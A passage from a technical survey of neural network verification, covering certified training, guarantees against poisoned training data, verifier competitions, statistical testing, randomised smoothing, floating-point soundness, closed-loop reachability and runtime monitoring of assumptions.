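Two papers from 2026 try to recover some of the lost accuracy by using an adversarially trained network as a teacher. In De Palma's, the new network imitates the teacher's internal features while the interval bounds keep it provable. Averaged over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, ordinary accuracy rose from 79.8 to 81.6 per cent and the proved share from 63.5 to 64.4 per cent. At 8/255 the proved share did not improve measurably. On ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the method reached 28.6 per cent ordinary accuracy and a proved share of 14.1 per cent. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) has the new network imitate the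 teacher's output probabilities instead, and reports proved shares of 65.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 28.2 per cent on TinyImageNet. Each training step needs only one additional run of the teacher, but the teacher has to be trained first.

Gains of this size are hard to interpret, because tuning alone can produce larger ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched automatically for good settings of four existing methods, with 300 trials per benchmark. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP's accuracy rose from the 67.6 per cent reported in CTBench to 76.3 per cent, and its proved share rose from 57.1 to 60.9 per cent. On TinyImageNet, plain MTL-IBP proved 30.7 per cent, more than the new method of Melis and colleagues, who had reported the best result to date. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues found only marginal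 progress since the first IBP training. The best result there, a proved share of 40.4 per cent, comes from SortNet, a different architecture whose output by construction cannot change faster than its input. Alternatives are limited, however. *Position* (2025) reports that until very recently these bounding schemes could hardly handle activation functions other than ReLU.

Kaulen and colleagues also criticise the field's habit of choosing settings by their results on the test images. When they instead set aside a fifth of the training images and used those to choose the settings, the results on the test images were almost always worse. Part of the drop may come from having fewer images left for training, but the published percentages are probably too high as forecasts for new images. The individual proofs are still valid, since a proof about the region around one image does not depend on how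 the team chose that image.

The next stage therefore receives a set of weights and a list of images, each with a proved region around it. For new images of the same kind, the percentage only estimates how often a verifier would succeed. It is also a poor guide to how the network handles other kinds of disturbance. In Mao and colleagues' tests with corrupted images, certified training helped against blur, noise and coarse pixels, but coped worse than ordinary training with changes in brightness and contrast, which fall well outside the small regions. The pedestrian camera faces such changes at dusk, so certified training could make it less reliable then.

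### When some of the training data may be altered

A proof about a trained network concerns its final weights, so it stays valid even if an attacker has tampered with the training data. But it covers only the regions in the specification. An attacker could plant a backdoor, for example by adding training pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticker, labelled "yield". Small regions around clean photographs would not include images with the sticker, so a proof about those regions would miss the backdoor. Another kind of guarantee covers the training process, by bounding how much the final model can change if at most n training examples are altered.

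Abstract Gradient Training applies interval arithmetic to the training run. It represents each weight as an interval that at first contains only the known starting value. At each step, it bounds the gradient of every example, which is the direction and strength of that example's effect on the weights. It then assumes that the n examples whose alteration would do the most harm have the largest possible gradients in the worst direction. The training procedure has to clip gradients at a fixed size, because otherwise the effect of an altered example would have no limit.

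To see how the bounds develop, suppose a model with a single weight w learns to predict the average of 100 sensor readings. The gradient for a reading y is w − y, clipped to between −1 and 1, and each training step subtracts 0.1 times the average gradient from w. If an attacker replaces one reading, its gradient changes by at most 2, so the average gradient changes by at most 0.02 and w changes by at most 0.002 in one step.

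From the second step on, w is uncertain, and so are the gradients of the honest readings. As long as clipping does not affect those readings, their gradients pull a displaced w back, and an exact calculation shows that w has moved by less than 0.018 after 20 steps. Interval arithmetic treats the old w and the w inside the gradient as unrelated, as it did with the two halves of the small ReLU network, so the computed displacement grows. The resulting bound after 20 steps is about 0.11, more than six times too wide.

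In a real network this happens for every weight, over thousands of steps, and the interval widths also multiply from layer to layer. Useful bounds are therefore limited to small networks, short training runs, or retraining a few final layers while the others stay fixed. The extra arithmetic is modest by comparison. When a layer's weights and inputs are both intervals, computing the new centres and radii takes three matrix products instead of one. However, memory use can rise sharply, because the program needs separate bounds for each example, while ordinary training needs only the average gradient of a batch.

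The verification stage receives an interval for every weight. If a verifier proves a property for all weights in these intervals, the property holds for every model that the training run could have produced with up to n altered examples, including the model that clean data would have produced. The guarantee assumes that the developer used the declared starting weights, order of examples and clipping limit, which a cryptographic proof of training could confirm. The value of n remains an assumption about how many examples an attacker can alter.

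Splitting the data avoids the growing intervals. The team divides the examples into, say, 50 groups by their position in the file, trains a separate network on each group and lets the 50 networks vote. An altered example can affect only the network trained on its group. If 34 networks vote "stop" and 10 vote "yield", switching 11 votes from "stop" to "yield" still leaves "stop" ahead by 23 to 21, so this answer is safe against 11 altered examples. The guarantee holds for networks of any size, and the total amount of training stays about the same because each network sees a fiftieth of the data. But each network learns from far fewer examples, which usually makes it less accurate, and every answer requires running all 50 networks. To prove robustness to pixel changes as well, a verifier has to account for all 50 networks and the vote.

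## Proving or bounding the behaviour of a trained network

Once training has fixed the weights, a verifier can examine what the network does with them. It receives a network f, a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the outputs, and has to decide whether this statement is true:

for every input x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))

For the small network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), P could require x to lie between −1 and 1, and Q could require y to be at most 1.5. A verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. Finding one disproves the property, but proving the property requires ruling out counterexamples across the whole input region, which contains too many inputs to test one by one.

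### Why no verifier is fast on every network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick because it only requires running the network once. But no known search method always finishes in time polynomial in the size of the network. Such a method would also make every other problem in NP solvable in polynomial time, including many scheduling and logic problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

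Verifying a network can be as hard as solving 3-SAT, an NP-complete logic puzzle. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to set each variable to yes or no so that every clause is true. SAT ReLU, a benchmark in the verifier competition VNN-COMP, turns such puzzles into networks. One way to do this is to write yes as 1 and no as 0, and to give each clause a term that is 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise. For the example clause, that term is ReLU(b − a − c). The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these terms, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Its second output is the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables, which is zero when each variable is 0 or 1 and positive when any lies in between. An input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 is therefore a solution of the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast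 on every network could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't establish how long it takes to verify any particular network. In the 2026 competition, four verifiers solved all 100 SAT ReLU problems, which had up to 100 variables.

The ACAS Xu aircraft networks show how far methods can improve despite the theorem. Each has 300 ReLUs, and each ReLU is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, returning 0. That makes 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a standard logic solver may end up solving a separate linear problem for every combination. Reluplex keeps a trial value for every neuron, repairs values that violate a constraint, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to. This let Katz and colleagues handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could.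 Their queries still took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of about two minutes per query.

A later stage can check a counterexample by rerunning it. If the verifier reports that no counterexample exists, there is usually no similarly short evidence to check, so the later stage has to trust the verifier or repeat the whole computation. Some researchers are building verifiers that output proofs that a simpler program can check, and Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term requirement for the competition.

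### Splitting the region

Interval bounds put the small network's output between 0 and 2, which is too wide to prove the limit of 1.5. Cutting the region at x = 0 solves this:

- If x lies between 0 and 1, then −x is never positive. ReLU(−x) is 0, and y lies between 0 and 1.
- If x lies between −1 and 0, then ReLU(x) is 0, and y again lies between 0 and 1.

The two pieces cover the whole region, and y stays below 1.5 in both, so the property holds. Branch and bound generalises this procedure. The program bounds the output over a region and is finished with that region if the bound proves the property. Otherwise, it looks for a counterexample there, and if it finds none, it splits the region in two and repeats the process on each half. It can split an input range, which works well for networks with few inputs, or split a ReLU into its active and inactive cases. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise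 Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Reluplex as a search of this kind that doesn't prioritise among the unresolved pieces.

The number of pieces depends heavily on how far the specification's limit is above the true maximum. For example, the summed output of 40 copies of the small network, each with its own input, has a true maximum of 40, but interval bounds give 80. Each cut at zero removes one ReLU from the sum and lowers the bound by 1 in both halves. Proving a limit of 79 therefore takes one cut and two pieces. A limit of 60 takes 20 cuts in every piece, or about a million pieces, and a limit of 40, the lowest that is still true, takes more than a trillion pieces.

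Better bounds can avoid most of this work. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. For the small network, the lines for x and −x add up to

(x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x cancels because the program keeps the lines as formulas in x until the end instead of reducing them to intervals. This proves that y is at most 1 without any cut and gives the exact maximum of 40 for the 40 copies. But the line is too high in the middle, by a half at z = 0. Such errors build up in deeper networks, so verifiers usually need both lines and cuts.

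### α,β-CROWN and its rivals

α,β-CROWN, the winner of the competition in 2025 and 2026, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs much of the work in parallel on a graphics processor. The α refers to the slope of the line below each ReLU. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays at or below ReLU(z), but some lines give better results than others. For ReLU(x) − x/2, whose smallest value is 0, both α = 0 and α = 1 give a lower bound of −0.5, while α = 0.5 gives exactly 0. The program adjusts the slopes step by step, much as training adjusts weights. The β parameters bring into the bounds the fact that a ReLU is active or inactive in the current piece.

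NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of active and inactive neurons leads to a contradiction, it records the conflict and does not try that combination again. PyRAT and CORA describe sets of values by zonotopes, which, unlike intervals, capture when two neurons depend on the same input. NNV and nnenum use star sets, which describe the set of possible outputs more exactly but require more computation.

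Vibecheck, new in 2026, came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, of Stony Brook University, produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It gave no wrong answers in the regular track. A team relying on such code for a safety claim would have particular reason to ask for proofs that another program can check.

### What verifiers solved in 2026

The 2026 competition had a regular track of 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems and an extended track of six benchmarks with 245 problems. Teams chose among three Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. Ten of the thirteen tools ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and an A10G graphics processor. The time limit varied by benchmark, from 20 seconds for short sentence classification problems to several minutes, and averaged about 140 seconds. Networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

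These are the regular-track results for eight of the tools. "No answer" includes timeouts, crashes, answers of "unknown" and benchmarks a team did not enter.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 208 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 265 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 694 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 642 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | 1,382 |
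| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 | 1,596 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 1,808 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 | 1,937 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94 per cent of these problems and all 245 in the extended track. A project should not expect the same rate on its own network. Almost a third of the regular problems come from one benchmark with two tiny sentence classifiers. People also choose the problems with the abilities of current tools in mind, and for some benchmarks they remove the easy ones.

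SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen entered as a baseline, runs an adversarial attack on the network and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It solved 46 per cent of the regular problems, including 149 of the 150 in malware classification. For ACAS Xu it proved only 54 properties, while the best tools proved 139, so splitting is worth the extra computation there.

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, the image classifier VGGNet16, although some allow only a single pixel to change. It proved only 123 of 200 properties for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Transformers multiply values that both depend on the input, and straight lines approximate such products poorly. No tool proved any of the 45 properties of traffic-sign networks whose weights are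 mostly restricted to −1 and 1, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them.

Longer time limits help only partly. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six networks from certified training, allowing 1,000 seconds for each. It timed out on 2,994, or five per cent. Those runs alone used the equivalent of almost 35 days on one machine and produced no answer. For CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of 2/255, he compared two versions of the same architecture:

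| Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The verifier cannot determine which network is more robust. It proved a smaller share of properties for the wider network than for the standard one, but if every property that timed out were true, the wider network's share would be 74.6 per cent, against 72.6 per cent for the standard one. A team that chose by the proved share might therefore choose the less robust network.

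### Wrong answers

The competition counts both false proofs and counterexamples that failed the organisers' check as wrong answers. Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955 wrong answers, partly because a late bug damaged the counterexamples it had found. Damaged counterexamples are harmless in a lifecycle, because anyone who reruns one notices the mistake.

False proofs are harder to notice because the organisers usually do not know the right answer and penalise a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported that all 200 properties of the vision transformers hold and received full marks. It also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) had reproduced a warning that the vision transformer benchmark may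 not reveal unsound verifiers, because its designers had removed most of the images for which an attack succeeded. ACT may have found a better method, but its score on this benchmark is weak evidence for that.

SoundnessBench tests verifiers on networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, Vibecheck 39, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT 7. Even a thorough search can therefore fail to find any counterexamples when they exist.

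SobolBox runs a network on many inputs, looks for extreme outputs and declares the property true if none of them violates it. This is not a proof, because the search can miss a counterexample. In the 2025 competition, which had 16 benchmarks in its regular track and nine in its extended track, SobolBox gave 55 wrong answers under the strict standard for counterexamples and 437 when the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth for rounding. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 problems without a wrong answer under either standard, and PyRAT solved about 2,090 with at most two wrong answers.

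### How many tests are enough

Tests can still support a precise claim, provided that it is about how often the network fails. Suppose a team draws n inputs independently from the distribution that the system will meet in use, and the network handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate were p or higher, the chance of such a clean run would be at most

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn)

The team wants this chance to be no more than a small number δ. Solving for n gives

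n ≥ ln(1/δ)/p

At 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the team needs about 3/p tests. This confidence level means that if the failure rate were p or higher, at most one such campaign in twenty would end without a failure.

| Failure rate to exclude | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

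If one test takes a hundredth of a second, 30,000 tests take five minutes and three billion take almost a year on one processor. If each test is an hour of driving, three billion tests take 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand cars. Raising the confidence requires comparatively few extra tests, because n grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

The formula applies to a network of any size or architecture and doesn't require knowing the weights, but someone has to recognise a wrong answer. For the pedestrian camera, people would have to label 30,000 images with an error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

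The tests also have to be independent. At 30 images a second, a car camera records 30,000 images in less than 17 minutes, but they show one road in one kind of weather. The result is also an average over the whole distribution. If one image in a hundred shows dusk, the network could fail on one dusk image in a hundred and still have an overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

A test run without failures supports a claim about later use only if later inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. It also covers only the network that the team tested. If the team finds a failure and retrains the network, it has to start the count again. If it keeps the network, it can include the failure in the calculation, but then needs about 47,000 tests in total to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence.

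Conformal prediction, another statistical method, gives a range for an output instead of a limit on a failure rate. Suppose a network estimates distances, and a team measures its error on 99 examples and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If a hundredth example comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th of the original errors. NNV and a related tool, n2v, offer this method for networks too large for their exact analysis. Under the competition's rules, a tool that reports "holds" on statistical grounds gets the same ten points as one with a proof, unless someone finds a counterexample. Anyone who uses the result at a later stage needs to know whether it rests on a proof or on statistics.

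### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also relies on sampling, but its guarantee covers every small change to a given image, including one that an attacker chooses. The program makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, runs the network on the noisy copies and returns the most frequent answer.

Suppose the network answers "stop" on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. Shifting the image by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. In the worst case, the share of "stop" answers falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The share stays above one half, and the majority answer stays "stop", as long as d is smaller than

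R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Nobody knows p exactly, so the program estimates a lower limit from n samples. If all n answers agree, the formula for clean test runs applies again, and p is at least δ^(1/n) with confidence 1 − δ. With σ = 0.25 (for pixel values between 0 and 1) and δ = 0.001, the guaranteed distance grows slowly:

| Samples per image, all in agreement | Lower limit on p | Guaranteed distance R |
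|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.95 |

If only 90 per cent of the answers agree, R cannot exceed 0.32, however many samples the program takes. More noise increases R for the same level of agreement, but it also hides detail, so the network needs training on noisy images and usually loses accuracy.

The distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, changing every value by 2/255 gives a distance of 0.43, which 1,000 samples can cover. Changing every value by 8/255 gives 1.74, which even 100,000 samples cannot cover. For VGGNet16, which has 150,528 input values, a change of 2/255 already gives a distance of about 3.

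Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works with any architecture, and each sample takes one ordinary run. At a thousandth of a second per run, 100,000 samples take 100 seconds for one image. A branch-and-bound verifier can take as long and still return no answer, but it runs before deployment. The smoothing guarantee applies only to the majority vote over the samples, so it does not cover a product that runs the network once on each image to save time.

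The guarantee for a single image requires no assumption about future images, because the program generates the randomness itself. Each guarantee has a chance of up to δ of being wrong, so about ten out of 10,000 images could have a false one. The share of test images with a guarantee predicts the share for new images only if the new images come from the same distribution, as with the proved shares from certified training.

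### Using a proof and a test together

A proof that a property holds for every input satisfying a condition P makes no assumption about how often each input occurs, but it covers only inputs that satisfy P. Tests can help to establish that later inputs will do so. Suppose a team finds that 30,000 independent inputs from real operation all satisfy P. The team can then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs violate P, and therefore that the property fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000. Nobody has to label these inputs, because a program can check whether they satisfy P. After retraining, the team needs a new proof but can keep the test results, as long as the new network does not change which inputs arrive. A car's controller does change them, because its steering determines the car's next position and so what it senses next.

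This works for ACAS Xu, where P is a set of ranges for five numbers, but not for the pedestrian camera, because almost every new photograph falls outside the small regions around the test images.

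## Keeping a proof valid in the deployed system

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over exact real numbers, but the deployed chip rounds its results and may add numbers in a different order. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the implementation gap. A second gap arises when the program controls something, because its outputs then influence its next inputs. Even if each output meets a specification, an engineer still doesn't know where the car or aircraft will be ten seconds later.

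### Same weights, different results

Computers round after every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers keep about seven digits, so the effect is much smaller, but a large network performs millions of additions.

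The ONNX file does not record the order of arithmetic operations. Graphics processors split a sum among parallel units, and libraries choose among several algorithms for the same layer depending on the workload. The same file can therefore give different outputs for the same input on two machines, or on one machine at different times.

Rounding can also make a property false. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can fall in 32-bit arithmetic, where it returns 0.9375 for 15 but about 0.93749994 for 15.000003.

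Quantisation makes a larger change. To save memory and time, teams often convert a network's weights from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, the available values are about 0.008 apart, so the conversion can move each weight by up to 0.004. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs of size 1, the sum could shift by almost 4 in the worst case. The old proof does not cover the new weights, as is also the case after retraining.

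### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact real-number output, even though the verifier computes with rounded numbers. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce, whatever precision and order of operations the environment uses.

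One study tested eight verifiers in ten configurations: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. The test networks recognised 98 per cent of handwritten digits in some environments, but in other environments some of the networks recognised almost none. A practically sound verifier would not have certified any of the networks' answers as robust. Every configuration failed on at least two of the networks, so none was practically sound.

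Szász and colleagues designed these networks to mislead verifiers, so their result does not show that rounding often invalidates proofs about ordinary networks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined three normally trained image classifiers. When the permitted changes to an image were of the usual sizes, an attack found no test image whose real-number certificate was false for the 32-bit program. False certificates existed only for changes of about two millionths or less. But Murray also showed that someone who controls the weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at the usual sizes. A team that buys a network from a supplier it doesn't trust therefore has more reason to worry about false certificates than a team that trained its own.

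Interval bounds easily achieve practical soundness if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the deployed system. If the order is unknown or varies, the verifier has to account for every possible order, and even ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways. Szász and colleagues prove that obvious choices, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always give the lowest possible result. They suspect, but have not proved, that finding the order that gives the lowest or highest result is NP-hard.

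A verifier only needs limits that are certain to contain a sum's smallest and largest possible computed values. Textbook error bounds provide such limits because they hold for every order of addition. These bounds are wide, so their practical value depends on how many proofs still succeed with them.

### What the repairs cost

Murray's certifier answers this for one kind of guarantee. Let m be the winning class's lead over a rival class, and L a limit on how fast this lead can change as the image changes. In exact arithmetic, no change up to a distance ε can alter the answer if m > L · ε. The floating-point version of the check is

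m > L · ε + E

where E bounds the effect of rounding, both on the image itself and on every image within distance ε. If m is 1, L is 2 and ε is 0.3, the certificate survives as long as E is below 0.4.

The table gives the share of test inputs that received a certificate. For the last column, the certifier also ran the network in 64-bit arithmetic on each input to replace some worst-case assumptions about rounding with measurements.

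| Data | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit, worst case | 32-bit, with measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| EMNIST (characters, 62 classes) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

Each certificate took a few milliseconds on a laptop, after a preparatory calculation of at most a few minutes per network. The loss is severe for CIFAR-10 because its inputs are very large relative to the permitted change. With 16-bit numbers, the certifier could not certify any input. The method covers only fully connected networks with simple activation functions, and Murray ran them one operation at a time on an ordinary processor. Murray's timings suggest that existing repairs can be practical for small 32-bit networks, although *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing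 the Verification Gap* (2026) describes them as far too inefficient for practical use.

Another repair is to verify the quantised network itself. Integer additions are exact unless they overflow, so their order no longer affects the result. For ordinary linear constraints and a fixed precision, verification is NP-complete, as it is for exact arithmetic. An earlier result had suggested that quantisation puts it in a harder complexity class, but *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) attributes the difference to a specification language that can refer to individual bits. However, α,β-CROWN and other mainstream verifiers work with real numbers, so the team has to use solvers for bit-level logic or integer programming instead.

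A team can also try to verify the C code that implements the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight leading software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave correct answers for 11 per cent of the programs and incorrect answers for 3 per cent, so about one in five of their answers was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

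Verified compilation needs no such analysis of the whole program. CompCert preserves the order and rounding of the operations in the C source, so interval bounds that follow the source also hold for the binary. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the environment, and fixing the order and rounding in this way would satisfy those assumptions. But the product then has to run plain sequential code instead of optimised graphics-processor libraries. That hardly matters for a controller with a few hundred neurons, but it could make a large image network too slow to use. Someone also has to show that the C code implements the network file, which is difficult while ONNX has no formal semantics. Teams that keep the graphics processor can use libraries with reproducible results, but *TAO* (2025) notes that these reduce performance considerably and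 take considerable engineering work.

### From single outputs to trajectories

Suppose a verifier proves that the neural network controlling a car always brakes when the car ahead is less than 20 metres away. Whether the cars collide still depends on their speeds, the brakes and what the network does next. The verifier therefore has to check the closed loop, meaning the network together with the environment that supplies its inputs and is changed by its outputs.

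Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach from a given set of starting states. One control cycle works like this:

1. The tool starts with a set of possible states, such as a range of distances and speeds.
2. It uses bound propagation to compute a set that contains every command the network could give in those states.
3. It solves the equations of motion for all these states and commands together, up to the moment when the next command is due.
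4. It checks whether any state along the way is forbidden. If none is, the states at the end of the cycle become the starting set for the next one.

If none of the computed sets contains a forbidden state through the last cycle, the tool has proved the system safe for that period. If one does, the system may still be safe, because the computed sets are larger than the true ones.

The excess can grow quickly. For example, a controller might move a vehicle at position x by −x/2 in each cycle, which halves its distance from the middle (x = 0). If the vehicle starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.001 of the middle after ten cycles. A tool that stores only intervals doesn't track how the command depends on the position. It adds a command between −0.5 and 0.5 to a position between −1 and 1 and gets a range from −1.5 to 1.5. The range grows by half in every cycle, and after ten cycles it extends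 from about −58 to 58.

Better tools keep the dependence by describing the states with zonotopes or with polynomials in the starting values, which gives the exact answer in this example. But most systems contain nonlinear functions, such as the sine of an angle, and the network contains many unstable neurons. The tool approximates both, which adds a small error in each cycle that later cycles can magnify. Splitting the starting set reduces the errors but multiplies the work. Halving the range of each of 12 state variables produces 4,096 cases.

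### ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify physical systems under computer control, has a category for neural network controllers. It complements VNN-COMP, which covers networks in isolation. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) performed on 12 benchmarks on the same 64-core server. The controllers had at most five hidden layers, a thousand neurons and 12 inputs.

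These are some of the results for three of the tools:

| Task and period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car, 5 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set altitude, 5 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | no proof |
| Keep a double pendulum within limits, 1 s | no proof | proved, 67 s | proved, 14 min |
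| Keep an airplane within limits, 2 s | disproved, 7 s | disproved, 6 s | disproved, 2 s |
| Steer a robot round an obstacle, 6 s: standard training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | no proof |
| The same task: training on sets of states | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
| Dock a spacecraft within a speed limit, 40 s | no proof | no proof | no proof |
| Balance a pole on a cart, 10 s | proved only for a smaller starting set, 227 s | no proof | no proof |

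For seven of the 12 benchmarks, at least one tool proved every property. These were the car, quadrotor and robot tasks, a single pendulum, a unicycle, a cart with a rotating weight, and the attitude control of a rigid body. The tools disproved the airplane property and the property for the double pendulum's second controller, which has stricter limits.

The specification of an aircraft collision avoidance benchmark requires safety whichever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses. The analysis covered only pilots who always choose the middle acceleration or always choose the worst one, so even the proofs cover less than the specification. The tools proved safety in three of the eight resulting cases and disproved it in five.

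Balancing a pole on a cart is difficult partly because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 cycles. CORA succeeded only after reducing each starting range to 40 per cent of its width, which leaves less than three per cent of the original set by volume. Docking is the only benchmark with a nonlinear specification, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this, but CORA's computed set also grew uncontrollably while its simulations looked stable. JuliaReach found a proof after halving the range of starting velocities.

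Training can make later verification easier. In the robot results, training on whole sets of states, a method related to certified training, reduced CORA's verification time by a factor of about 180 and allowed JuliaReach to prove the property.

The proofs also depend on how the model treats time. In the benchmarks, the controller reads the state at regular intervals and holds its command constant in between. immrax models the controller as reacting continuously, and with that model it disproved the single-pendulum property that the other three tools had proved.

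All these results concern idealised equations. For instance, the airplane's mass and gravity are both set to 1. The controllers receive the state without sensor error, and the proofs cover at most 40 seconds. The proof about the car in the crosswind allowed for sensor error and used induction to cover any number of steps. A reachability proof can also be extended to any number of cycles if the set at the end of a cycle lies inside the starting set, because the same argument then applies again.

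### When the controller relies on a camera

When the sensor is a camera, the network receives an image instead of the state. A grey-scale image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 values, compared with at most 12 inputs in ARCH-COMP. The greater difficulty is in the first two steps of the control cycle, where the tool must compute the set of images that the camera could produce from a set of positions. That set also depends on light, weather and everything else in view. Nobody has a formula for it, and using a separate interval for each pixel would include mostly images that no camera could take.

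One way round this is to train a second network that generates images from the position and a few extra variables, then verify the two networks together. Researchers have tried this with TaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. The proof covers the images the generator can produce, and only tests can show how well these images match those from a real camera. The lens, the sensor and the image-processing software all affect the match. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a measured difference of six per cent in accuracy between complete image-recognition pipelines.

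The other way is to leave the images out of the proof. The team assumes that the position estimate is never wrong by more than, say, 0.25 metres, proves the closed loop safe under this assumption, and tests the camera network against it. But tests can only put an upper bound on how often the assumption fails. At 30 images a second, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means about 11 bad estimates an hour. These are likely to come in groups, because a shadow that causes a bad estimate in one image will usually still be there in the next. The team would therefore need to prove how many bad estimates in a row the car can tolerate, and how wrong they can be.

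## Monitoring in operation and verifying again after changes

Every proof about a deployed system starts from assumptions, such as a limit on sensor error or a range of speeds. A runtime monitor checks such assumptions while the system runs. If the monitor works, it establishes that present conditions are among those for which the team proved the system safe, which nobody can do in advance.

*Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) separates the instrumentation, which measures something about the system, from the monitor, which compares the measurement with a criterion and returns a verdict. In conventional software, engineers can often measure the relevant fact directly, but a neural network that processes camera images gives no direct sign of whether its answer is right. Engineers therefore have to measure a surrogate, such as how unusual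 the image is.

### Checking the assumptions of a proof

The proof about the car in the crosswind assumed that the wind speed shifts by at most 1 per time step and that each position reading is off by at most 0.25. The car has no instrument for the wind, but a monitor can estimate the shift from three successive readings and the controller's output:

estimated shift = next reading − 2 · current reading + previous reading − controller output

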